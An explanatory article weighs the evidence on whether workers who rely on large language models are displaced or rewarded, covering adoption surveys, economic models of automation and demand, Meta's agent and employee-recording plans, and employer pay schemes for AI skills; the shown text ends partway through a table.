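# Are people who rely on language models at work displaced or rewarded? The arguments and the evidence on jobs, pay and productivity

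## What relying on a language model at work means, and how many people do it

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to write, summarise, code and analyse on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Many people now use them for part of their job, and people disagree about whether this puts their jobs at risk or helps them get ahead.

A claims analyst at an insurance company, for example, might send her manager a four-page report on the week's claims every Friday. Writing it used to take most of Thursday afternoon, but now an LLM drafts it in a few minutes and she spends half an hour correcting it. Some people would predict that her job is at risk, because she has shown her employer that the report needs only an LLM and half an hour of somebody's attention, not a claims analyst, and the employer will eventually act on that. Others would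 predict that the company will keep her, promote her and pay her more, because her manager wants the report and doesn't much care how she wrote it, and she now has most of an afternoon free for other work. Both sides agree that she gets more done, but disagree about what her employer will do with the time she saves.

### Degrees of reliance

People who say they "rely on AI" may mean different things. The analyst might ask the LLM for a first draft and then rewrite it, so that the report still depends on what she knows about claims. She might hand over the whole task, glance at the result and send it. Or she might manage agents, which are LLMs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One might pull the figures, another build the charts and a third write the text, while she decides what they should do and checks their work.

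Economists separate automating use, where AI does a task in place of a person, from complementary use, where it helps the person do the task. The same use can be both, depending on whether one looks at a single task or a whole job. If an analyst has an LLM write an entire report and spends the time saved negotiating with repair shops, the LLM has automated the report and complemented her job.

So far AI mostly does part of a task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July about how they use AI for ten common office tasks (*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). AI did most or all of the work for 10 per cent of the people who design software, and for fewer than 7 per cent of the people doing each of the other tasks. But workers used 66 per cent of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. This could mean that the drafts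 were good or that workers didn't check them carefully, and Epoch AI warns against treating the figure as a measure of quality.

A fifth of respondents in that survey said that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. So when the analyst relies on an LLM, someone else may lose work, such as the freelancer who used to make her charts.

People who use AI more often are more likely to use it for work like hers. In a poll with the broadcaster CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 47 per cent of daily users create documents and reports with AI, compared with 26 per cent of weekly users. Supervising agents is probably still rare outside software. Epoch AI, on its page *AI adoption and use*, reported in October 2026 that researchers at OpenAI, which builds the technology, had recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month.

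How much the analyst could hand over depends on what the models can do. In late 2026 they can do a great deal of office work, but not all of it to the standard of a good employee. OpenAI's own description of its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising calendars and drafting summaries. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, where agents attempt multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting, the top score in September was about 75 per cent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models averaged 65 per cent. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest leading ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2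 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. But agents are improving quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of freelance projects on which human judges rated an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in under a year. Many of those projects involve 3D models, video or architecture, and a weekly report with a fixed form and known sources is easier to hand over.

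### What counts as displacement or reward

Displacement here means losing work or pay because of AI. Layoffs are the most visible form, but it also includes vacancies that a firm never advertises, tasks that pass from a person to a model, and pay that falls or stops rising as a result. Reward means a gain from the employer for using AI or for the output it yields, such as a raise, a promotion, a better review or a more secure job. Saving an hour counts as neither until the employer responds to it. One person can be both displaced and rewarded, as the analyst would be if she lost the report to a model and won a promotion in the same month.

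Researchers look for these outcomes by comparing AI users with non-users, firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, or exposed occupations with the rest. Exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. People often treat the three comparisons as interchangeable, but they can give opposite results at the same time. Suppose that two insurers employ 100 claims analysts each. One adopts LLMs, settles claims faster and takes customers from the other. After two years it has 110 analysts and its rival has 70. Within the adopting firm, analysts who use the LLM got raises of 5 per cent and the others got 2 per cent. Users got larger raises than non-users and the adopting firm grew while its rival shrank, yet the occupation lost 20 of its 200 jobs. Each of these results is accurate, but reporting only one could easily mislead.

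The comparison of users with non-users also includes only people who have jobs, so it leaves out a graduate whom neither insurer hired.

Workers' impressions already differ along these lines. Among daily users in the SurveyMonkey poll, 27 per cent said that AI makes their job feel more secure and 22 per cent less secure. But employees of organisations that have adopted AI are more worried than US employees overall. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026) gives Gallup figures in which 23 per cent of them think it likely that technology will replace their job within five years, compared with 18 per cent of all US employees. Both surveys measure feelings and they asked different questions, so they show only that the choice of comparison matters.

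### Selection, exposure and difference-in-differences

If AI users earn more than their colleagues, the gap may be due to selection, because people who take up AI already differed from those who do not. For example, an analyst who tried an LLM in its first month may be ambitious, and her manager may have been about to promote her anyway.

A common remedy is to compare only people of the same age, education and sex, but this probably removes little of what sets keen users apart from other workers. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they do and which they do with AI. Some workers consistently used AI for more tasks than others who do similar work, and age, education and sex explained little of the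 difference. Experience with AI seemed to explain more.

The same survey shows that exposure is a poor stand-in for actual use. Exposure scores accounted for between 5 and 53 per cent of the differences in use across occupations, depending on which score the economists chose. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), their own summary for Equitable Growth, reports that exposure scores imply 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8 per cent do, plausibly because they handle sensitive records. About 71 per cent of special education teachers use it, roughly double the prediction. If hiring of medical secretaries fell, their high exposure score would therefore be weak evidence that AI was the cause.

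Difference-in-differences is the method that researchers most often use to get round selection. They take the change over time in one group and subtract the change over the same period in a similar group that AI did not affect:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{users after} - \text{users before}) - (\text{others after} - \text{others before})$$

If LLM users' average pay rose from $50,000 to $54,000 while similar non-users' pay rose from $47,000 to $50,000, the estimated effect is $4,000 − $3,000 = $1,000. Comparing only their final pay would give $4,000, but $3,000 of that gap existed at the start.

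The subtraction works only if both groups would have had the same raise without AI. If users' pay was already rising faster, part of the $1,000 would have come anyway. The method also fails if AI changes the work of non-users, because they are then no longer an unaffected comparison group. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) applied difference-in-differences to Danish pay records and ruled out average effects on users' earnings above 2 per cent. They also found new AI-related tasks among workers who had never used a chatbot, which is evidence of the second problem.

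### How many people use it

Published figures for AI use at work run from 12 to over 60 per cent, mostly because the surveys count different things. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports how often US employees use AI in their role. Bick and colleagues ask whether people use generative AI for their job at all, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes their latest results. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) counts anyone who has ever used AI for one of 11 job tasks, and defines AI broadly enough to include voice recognition. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) presents counts of firms alongside counts of workers. For Europe, Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers.

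| Source | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | August 2026 | US employees who use AI daily | 16% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | the same, a few times a week or more | 32% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | the same, a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Equitable Growth | May 2026 | US workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Harvard University | August 2026 | US workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% |
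| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | US workers who have used AI for any of 11 tasks | 55% |
| SurveyMonkey | August 2026 | workers who use AI at work, however rarely | 63% |
| Allen | end of 2025 | US firms that have adopted AI | 18% |
| Henseke | 2024 | workers in 35 European countries who use generative AI for their job | 12% |

The drop from 45 to 40.5 per cent between May and August rests on a single reading and may reflect a difference in measurement, so it is not enough to show that use declined. Use has clearly grown over the longer run, from 33 per cent in August 2024 by the same economists' figures. Near-daily use for any purpose, not only work, has grown faster. Edelman found in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August.

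Use of generative AI is widespread but takes up a small share of work time. According to Harvard University's tracker, workers spend 5.3 per cent of all work hours using it. Bick and colleagues found no task for which more than 70 per cent of the people who do it use AI, so an analyst who writes reports with a language model almost certainly has a colleague who writes the same kind of report without one.

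Use also rises with rank and pay. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* found that 51 per cent of leaders used AI at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2026, against 36 per cent of managers and 26 per cent of employees who manage nobody. The gap between leaders and non-managers has grown from 8 points in 2023 to 25. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), which uses Gallup's panel, found frequent use among nearly 46 per cent of people earning more than $180,000 and about 19 per cent of those earning under $48,000. Desk work explains some of the difference, since Gallup found in late 2025 that 66 per cent of employees whose jobs can be done remotely used AI, against 32 per cent of other employees. But desk work and access to the tools do not explain all of it. Even in organisations that supply AI tools, Gallup found frequent use among 67 per cent of leaders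 and 46 per cent of non-managers. A pay gap between users and non-users therefore largely reflects differences in rank unless the comparison allows for them.

European figures are older and lower. Henseke's 12 per cent is based mostly on data from the first half of 2024, and national shares ranged from under 3 per cent to about a quarter. Some workers there use generative AI without their employer's involvement. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), 65 per cent of European public-sector respondents used generative AI, but only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted any AI.

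The best evidence of how much the employer matters comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. Among those whose employer neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40 per cent had used one at work and about 7 per cent used one daily. Where the employer did all three, 93 per cent had used one and 28 per cent used one daily. Part of that gap must be selection, because firms that buy chatbots and train people on them probably employ more people who would have tried them anyway.

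The 40 per cent figure is harder to reconcile with the prediction that the analyst will give herself away. An employer that has neither bought a tool nor asked about its use cannot easily tell which Friday reports an LLM drafted, and 55 per cent of workers in the SurveyMonkey poll said that their employer has no official AI policy. A company that supplies the chatbot already knows that she uses one, and it has to justify the cost.

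## The case that relying on AI makes a worker replaceable

People who warn workers against relying on AI expect employers to decide, sooner or later, that the simplest way to justify the cost of a chatbot is to employ fewer analysts. They think the workers who relied on AI most will have supplied the evidence for that decision. *AI will replace you at your job if you let it* (2025), a column on Technically, a site that explains technology to lay readers, is a typical example of this argument. The columnist writes that people who "carelessly offload the core and soul" of a job to AI cannot be surprised when someone decides that AI can do it instead of them.

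The columnist thinks bosses will at some point realise that AI is doing the job of some workers, such as the software engineer whose coding tool writes everything with little oversight, or the sales representative who has ChatGPT write every email to prospective customers and changes nothing. The columnist does not expect AI to put masses of people out of work.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

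1. The model does the core of the worker's job.
2. The employer can see this, or will find out.
3. The employer can buy the model without the worker.
4. What the worker adds to the model's output is worth less than the wage.

If all four are true, the employer saves money by dropping the worker. In most office jobs at least one still seems to be false, but which one varies by job.

### Whether the model does the core of the job

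The analyst's report used to take about a tenth of her week. If she spends the rest of the week assessing claims and arguing with repair shops, the LLM has taken over a task that is probably not central to her job. A freelance translator is in a worse position, because the client buys only the text. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on generative AI and work, found that demand on online freelance platforms fell by 20 to 50 per cent for skills that AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation.

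All four premises are nearly true in that market. The client sees only the text, can get a similar one from a chatbot, and has no employment contract to end. But demand fell for the skill, whoever offered it, so the fall is not evidence that translators who used AI lost more work than those who refused to.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also sort tasks into simple and complex ones. They ask how much knowledge a task takes, how clear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs, and they call a task complex if it is demanding in at least three of these respects. By that test the analyst's report is simple. Settling a disputed invoice with a repair shop is complex, since the analyst has to know the policy, the shop's history and what her manager will accept. The first premise is most plausible for jobs that consist mainly of simple tasks, like sending standard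 sales emails or writing product descriptions. For other jobs there is less to go on, because more than 70 per cent of the experiments in the review tested simple tasks.

Epoch AI's survey showed that few people so far hand over the core of their work to AI. More will probably do so as agents improve, so a job that doesn't fit the first premise today may fit it in a few years.

### What the employer can see

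Bussewitz (2026) reports in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* that thousands of employers already use software to track workers' whereabouts, communications and productivity. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that employers can now build "dossiers" on their staff and use them to punish people or try to predict what they will do.

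With software of this kind, the insurer would probably see that the analyst finished her report two hours early, but not why, unless the company also supplies the chatbot and can read her prompts.

However, instead of watching the analyst, the manager could paste the week's figures into a chatbot. If the draft is good, the manager knows that the report no longer has to take an afternoon, whether or not the analyst ever used an LLM. Hiding her use therefore protects her less than she might think. The second premise is also likely to come true for any task that a manager can easily try out, but unlikely to for work that depends on months of correspondence and phone calls.

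A boss who finds out would not necessarily dismiss the worker. *Technically* gives no example of a boss who found out and acted on it, so that step in the argument rests on its plausibility.

### Buying the model without the worker

An LLM subscription costs far less than a salary, but the insurer would also need someone to give the model the right data, notice when a figure looks wrong and send the report to the right people. If the manager does this, the work moves to a more expensive person. That is still worthwhile if it takes half an hour a week, but much less so if the manager has to do it for every task of every analyst.

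Meta came closer than most employers to testing this premise on a large scale. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes Project OT (Organisation Transformation), a plan Meta's leaders drew up in January 2026. AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of "talent-dense" staff would supervise them. In scenario exercises, executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 per cent. They scheduled one wave of changes for May and another for November.

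Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, on 20 May. The night before, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had called off planning for another round of layoffs in November. According to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026), Meta's own data showed that AI agents were producing far more code but few more features. Writing code evidently did not limit the number of features, and the people who decide what to build and make the parts work together were harder to do without.

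Both sides can use this case. Meta has money, engineers and its own AI models, and it still could not get the gains it hoped for from agents. But it has acknowledged making the plan, so it is reasonable to think that employers want to buy the model without the worker. It is also uncertain whether the agents' shortcomings stopped the second wave. Employees were in open revolt, some investors were questioning Meta's spending on AI, and Reuters could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind. The data come from the first half of 2026, and newer agents might do better.

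### What the worker adds

When people explain why AI will not replace them, they usually mention checking, accountability, context or contact with clients. These protect a worker to different degrees.

Checking protects the analyst only if she catches mistakes. Some of the gains that inexperienced workers make with AI may reflect what del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call "passive pasting", which means submitting the AI's output unchanged. An employer who notices this will see that the worker adds almost nothing to that task. *Technically* reports that some junior finance staff now have AI build an entire financial model, the spreadsheet that forecasts a company's revenue and costs. They can't explain the forecast, or say what happens when an assumption changes, because they have never built a model themselves. They may also not learn the skill that would make them worth more later. The columnist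 advises building the structure of the model oneself and using AI for the repetitive copying and for testing scenarios.

Somebody has to answer for a report that understates the week's losses, so the need for accountability keeps some people in work. It does little to protect any particular worker, because a manager can answer for the report and one person can sign off on the work of several AI agents.

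Knowing the context of the work gives a worker better protection. If an analyst knows that one repair shop always pads its invoices, and has never written this down, a model won't have that information. She loses this advantage once she has included the information in enough prompts.

Contact with clients is probably the hardest part of a job to replace, but its value is hard to measure, and employers tend to act on what they can measure. Bussewitz describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, who advised patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and often worked through interpreters. Her managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. Workers can therefore be harmed even when the fourth premise is false, because an employer may underestimate what they add.

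The employer may also replace the worker with a lower-paid person. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that technology can raise wages when it takes over the parts of a job that need little expertise, because the expert's remaining work becomes more valuable. When it makes the expert part available to more people, more of them can do the job and wages can fall. If a new graduate with an LLM can write the claims report as well as the analyst can, the analyst can lose out to the graduate. This argument seems stronger than the usual one because it doesn't require the model to work alone.

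For most office workers, though, AI saves a few hours here and there. That is not enough to eliminate any one person's job, but the hours add up across a team. If twelve analysts each cut a weekly four-hour report to half an hour, they save 42 hours a week between them, slightly more than one full-time job. The insurer could then manage with eleven, even though the argument's first premise is false for all twelve.

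### Tasks taken away and tasks added

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a standard economic model in which production is a range of tasks, each done by either labour or capital, which includes software. The tasks are ordered from the smallest human advantage to the largest. Capital does the tasks up to a point $I$, and people do the rest, up to $N$. Automation raises $I$, so capital takes over tasks that people used to do. This is the displacement effect. New tasks in which people have the advantage raise $N$, which is the reinstatement effect.

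The line always has length 1, because the oldest tasks drop off as new ones arrive. In the simplest case, where each task accounts for a fixed share of costs, labour's share of the value produced is the length of its part of the line:

$$\text{wage bill} = \text{value added} \times (N - I)$$

Suppose that $N$ is 1 and $I$ is 0.4, so that 60 cents of every dollar of value added go to workers. If automation raises $I$ to 0.5, workers' share falls to 50 cents. The wage bill then falls by a sixth if value added stays the same, and value added must rise by 20 per cent to restore it. If new tasks also raise $N$ to 1.1, workers' share returns to 60 cents.

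Automation also raises value added by making production cheaper, which increases demand for people in the tasks that remain. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect, and its size depends on how much better the machine is than the worker. If software does the newly automated tenth of the work for 10 per cent less than people did, total costs fall by only about 1 per cent, far too little to offset labour's lost share. Labour demand is therefore most likely to fall when the displaced workers were low-paid and the technology is only slightly better than they were. An LLM that writes reports for slightly less than an analyst costs is worse for analysts as a group than one that writes the same reports for almost nothing.

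Past employment growth gives some reason to expect new tasks, since about half of the growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks changed. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that US displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened over the three decades before their paper. Their model describes industries and whole economies, and it doesn't establish that the person who loses a task will get the new one, or that the adjustment will come through jobs rather than pay.

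In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, the source of Henseke's adoption figures, 24 per cent of workers said that technology had removed some of their tasks and 34 per cent said that it had created new ones. Among people who work with computers, Henseke found that AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to report losing tasks and 10 points more likely to report new ones, after allowing for differences in occupation, industry, country and use of other digital tools. This appears to fit the model well, with displacement and reinstatement happening to the same kind of worker.

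This may again be selection, though, since people whose jobs were already changing might be more likely to take up AI. Henseke therefore sorted the workers into 344 groups by broad occupation and country, and checked whether groups that used more AI reported more change. They did, but for lost tasks the link shrank by about four-fifths once the comparison allowed for occupation. Henseke then predicted each group's AI use from how exposed the occupation is and how widely its country uses AI, and looked only at the differences in use that this prediction explains. That test found no clear effect on tasks lost or gained.

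This is better evidence about lost tasks than about new ones. For lost tasks the estimate was negative, and its margin of error rules out an effect as large as the 13-point gap. For new tasks the margin of error is so wide that the effect could be as large as the 10-point gap. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, which Henseke cites, about 8 per cent of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks because of AI, as did 17 per cent of those whose employers promoted it. The European interviews also took place when few people had an agent that could do a whole task, and the questions were about technology in general.

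### Ten workers and the demand for their work

The four premises leave out how much work the employer wants done. Suppose that ten workers each become 25 per cent more productive and the saving passes fully into prices. Each unit of output now takes 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the labour it used to, so the price falls by 20 per cent and customers buy more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. With an elasticity of $\varepsilon$, sales grow by a factor of $1.25^{\varepsilon}$. Each worker produces 1.25 times as much, so the number of workers the firm needs is

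$$10 \times \frac{1.25^{\varepsilon}}{1.25} = 10 \times 1.25^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

At an elasticity of 1, sales grow as fast as productivity, so all ten workers keep their jobs. The team shrinks if the elasticity is lower and grows if it is higher.

The assumption that the whole saving reaches the customer matters a lot. In the last column below, the price falls by only 10 per cent, which could happen if the firm keeps half of the saving as profit or if wages are only half of its costs.

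| Elasticity of demand | Workers needed if the price falls by 20% | Workers needed if the price falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 9.9 |

With the smaller price cut, the firm needs more than ten people only if the elasticity is above about 2.1. Cheaper services attract more customers, but the firm would need a lot of new customers to keep every job.

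The relevant elasticity also depends on who is buying. The analyst's manager wants one report a week and would not want two if they were cheaper, so the elasticity of demand for that report is close to 0. The insurer's sales may respond strongly if it alone cuts prices, because it can take customers from its rivals. If every insurer adopts the same tools and cuts prices together, none gains on the others, and the industry can grow only if people buy more insurance.

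### Who goes if the team shrinks

A firm that needs fewer people still has to choose who leaves. Suppose an office has 100 analysts on equal pay, and 60 use AI and produce 25 per cent more, while the other 40 work as they always did. Together they now do the work of 60 × 1.25 + 40 = 115 people. If the firm needs only the original amount of work, it can dismiss either 15 non-users or 12 users, and dismissing the non-users saves three more salaries.

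If it does that, the office has lost 15 per cent of its jobs because of AI, and every AI user still has one.

The main weakness in the warning that people bring replacement on themselves by using AI is that avoiding AI doesn't make their tasks harder to automate. An analyst who writes a report by hand is doing the same replaceable task as a colleague who uses an LLM, and she takes longer over it. Once one person in the office has shown that an LLM can draft the report, everyone who writes it is easier to replace, including those who refuse to use the tool. The argument gives a fairly good reason to worry about an occupation made up of simple tasks, but a much weaker reason to think that AI users in that occupation will be replaced first.

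There are exceptions. An analyst who is the only person writing such reports has no slower colleague who would be let go before her. And a manager who learns that someone has been pasting in AI drafts without reading them might well prefer a slower worker who understands the claims.

### Recording staff work to train agents

Some people also worry that employees who work through AI help to build their own replacement, because the work leaves a record. The analyst's prompts describe how to write the report, and her edits to the LLM's drafts show what it gets wrong. An insurer that kept both could use them to write instructions for an agent, or give them to her successor.

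Meta is again the best-documented case of an employer recording its staff's work to train agents. In April 2026 it began installing software on its US employees' computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots. Meta told employees in a memo that they could help its models improve "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes another memo, in which the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees "direct, review and help them improve". When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth answered that nobody could on a work laptop. In the same week Meta announced its May layoffs and said it would leave 6,000 open positions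 unfilled.

More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Some objected that it could capture passwords and immigration documents, and others feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements. In June the company let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It then suspended the programme after an engineer found that employees across the company could access the data, including private conversations. The programme was still suspended in September, but Meta had not cancelled it and indicated that it would be optional if it returned.

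Reporters have documented the recording, its stated purpose of training agents to do office work, and a separate plan to hand employees' work to agents. The two efforts overlapped at least in aim. Stan notes that Meta told Reuters Project OT included moving staff into priority areas such as producing training data. Nobody has shown that the recordings taught an agent to do a particular person's job, or that anyone lost a job as a result. Meta has not explained how it used the data, or whether it trained any model on them. Its promise not to use the data in performance reviews does not address the fear of replacement.

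It is also unclear how much such recordings could teach an agent about a job. Meta said that it wanted examples of people choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, which its models handled badly. Almost every office job uses these skills, and learning them would not teach an agent which repair shop pads its invoices. But an agent needs them to work in the same programs as the analyst, so improving them could make the third premise more plausible for many jobs at once.

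Most employers don't develop AI models and have less use for their employees' keystrokes than Meta does. Those that record keystrokes anyway will probably record all their employees, including those who don't use an LLM, as Meta did in the United States. Meta did not track its staff in Europe, where, according to Platformer, privacy law and worker protections rule out this kind of tracking.

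## The case that employers reward workers who produce more with AI

An AI user who keeps her job because slower colleagues lost theirs has not gained much. People who recommend relying on AI usually promise more, and expect the analyst's manager to promote her or raise her pay before another insurer makes her an offer.

Proponents argue that AI improves people's results, and that managers judge workers by results without much minding how they got them. In their view, few people use AI really well, so employers have to pay to keep those who do. They also expect workers who ignore AI to fall behind their colleagues, and firms that ignore it to lose customers to firms that use it.

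Suppose analysts earn $60,000 and this one, using an LLM, does as much work as 1.25 ordinary analysts. If she left, the insurer would have to spend $75,000 on salaries to get the same work done, so it could raise her pay by almost $15,000 and still prefer to keep her. But if a new analyst could match her after a week of training, the insurer could replace her for $60,000 plus the cost of that week, and it would have no need to give her the raise. Her raise depends both on how much AI adds to her work and on how hard it is to find someone else who uses it as well as she does.

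### Whether managers care only about results

Managers can often judge only the result, because nobody tells them how the work was done. In a survey by the company Use.AI, reported by Euronews (2026), 39 per cent of workers said they had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning it, 30 per cent said they had accepted praise for work that AI largely produced, and 19 per cent said AI-assisted work had contributed to a promotion. The reported promotions fit the view that employers reward workers who produce more with AI, though people who are promoted rarely know which piece of work earned the promotion.

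Managers who do know that an employee used AI seem to judge differently. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors trusted employees much less often if they had used AI. But the software company Atlassian reports that the penalty for admitting AI use almost disappears in companies that celebrate AI.

The manager also has to want the extra results. Nobody needs a second claims report each week, so the analyst has to use the saved afternoon for something else, such as settling more disputed invoices, and some employers don't plan for that. Fortune (2026) reports research by the Boston Consulting Group in which half of respondents said they were not using the time AI saved them for more strategic work. A partner at the consultancy blamed leaders who can't explain why and how they want staff to use AI.

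### Whether good users are hard to find

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that employers reward workers who produce more with AI. It uses a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults from the summer of 2026. More than half of workers do not use AI regularly, and the 9 per cent who say it saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved.

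Skill may explain less of this than it seems to. Time savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority, and senior people probably have more tasks to hand over and more say in how to do them. However skilled the analyst is with an LLM, she can't save eight hours a week on a report that took her four.

Her advantage also shrinks as her colleagues catch up. If every analyst learned to do the work that 1.25 analysts do now, the insurer could get that much from any analyst for $60,000, and it would become the standard for the job. Some employers already seem to be raising the standard. In a survey of about 2,000 workers by WalkMe, which helps companies get their staff to use new software, more than half said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time, according to CIO Dive.

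Competition between firms gives employers a reason to favour keen AI users now. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), an article for the software research programme DORA, describes technology leaders who think their companies will not survive unless developers change how they work. But this helps keen AI users only as long as other staff hold back from using it.

### The slogan that someone using AI will take your job

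Many people know this argument as the slogan "AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will." The economist Richard Baldwin and Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School offered versions of it in 2023, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, later repeated it. Romero (2024), in *AI Won't Take Your Job, a Person Using AI Will*, suggests that it caught on because people found it easier to believe than the older warning that AI itself would replace them. As a writer, he couldn't imagine ChatGPT doing his job, but he could imagine a freelancer across the Atlantic managing a swarm of bots and doing the work of five or ten writers.

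Romero's own, more cheerful version is that the person most likely to replace you is yourself, once you start using AI. This may be true of any one worker, but it can't be true of all of them unless demand grows. In the example of the 100 analysts, the insurer no longer needed the 15 jobs that the non-users lost, so nobody using AI took them.

Sangeet Paul Choudary, who writes about business strategy, calls the slogan "true, but utterly useless" in *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'*. He argues that people who repeat it imagine two workers competing for the same job, when AI may change the job or remove the reason for it. His clearest example is typists. Employers paid them because correcting a typed document was slow and expensive, and word processors made it cheap. Typists assumed that learning the new machines would protect them, but once everyone could edit their own documents,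 typing no longer justified a full-time job, however good the typist.

Choudary also doubts that people who keep their jobs will keep their pay. He writes that session musicians have more work than ever since streaming arrived, but at rates that no longer justify the effort. AI could similarly lower pay where it makes expert skills common, and the gains would go to whoever controls something scarce. He says fast-fashion factories became much more productive, but companies such as Shein, which decide what gets made and when, captured almost all of the value. Whole workplaces can also lose out. Dockworkers worried that cranes would take their jobs, but shipping containers then made some ports, such as Liverpool, irrelevant.

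These are analogies, and Choudary offers no data on AI. The typists are also an imperfect guide to what will happen to the analyst, because typing was nearly their whole job and the report is about a tenth of hers.

The best reply to Choudary is that none of these examples gives anyone a reason to avoid AI. Typists who refused to use word processors were no safer than those who learned to use them. Another of his examples supports the slogan, since people who mastered Excel gained a great deal of influence in the 1990s, as companies began to base decisions on spreadsheets. Someone who wants to know how AI will reorganize claims handling will probably find out sooner by using it.

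This reply doesn't answer the objection about pay. Suppose that analysts earn $60,000 today, and that in a few years those who use AI earn $55,000 and those who don't earn $50,000. AI users would earn $5,000 more than non-users, as the slogan implies, but every analyst would earn less than today.

### What employers pay for and what they require

Employers seem more willing to promise extra pay for AI skills than to provide it. In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 72 per cent said they would pay more for recruits with such skills (Burleigh, 2026). A quarter of financial firms tie pay and promotions to AI proficiency, according to a survey of 500 companies by Selby Jennings, which recruits for financial firms (Angelo, 2026). Recruiters benefit from findings like these because many of them charge a percentage of the salary.

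In a survey by the pay-data company Payscale, 55 per cent of organisations had made no pay adjustment for AI skills, while 61 per cent had added such skills to existing jobs (EconoTimes, *Payscale Survey Finds 55% of Organizations Made No AI Pay Changes*). If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 16 per cent of them added AI skills to jobs without adjusting pay for them.

Employers that do pay more for AI skills often use bonuses and performance pools because they have not updated the salary range for each job, according to Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren't budging* (2026). Workers can't count on a bonus every year, whereas a raise normally lasts.

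*This company is giving workers a raise for using AI* (Stoller, 2026) reported that from April, managers at Omnisend, a London-based marketing software firm, would give standout AI users 2 to 4 per cent on top of the annual raise. Managers consider how much time or money an employee has saved with AI, the results, and how far the employee has adopted it. Omnisend budgeted for all of its roughly 250 employees to get the raise eventually, and just over half got it in the first quarter, according to a follow-up in Fortune (2026). For an analyst on $60,000, 4 per cent is $2,400, about a sixth of the $15,000 that her extra output was worth in the example above.

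Most of what is public about such schemes comes from the companies themselves. The table below has two exceptions, Meta's rule and Salesforce's. Business Insider reported Meta's rule in 2025 from an internal memo, and a Salesforce engineer described that company's rule to Gergely Orosz for *The Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for software engineers. The trade publication HR Grapevine (2026) collected the three bonus schemes. The chief executive of the consultancy Accenture stated its rule publicly, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Shopify's chief executive published its rule in a 2025 memo. Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, described its policy to Stoller for *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026).

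| Employer | What it does | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Asks about AI use in performance reviews | Company statement |
| Meta | Assesses staff on their "AI-driven impact" from 2026 | Press report of a memo |
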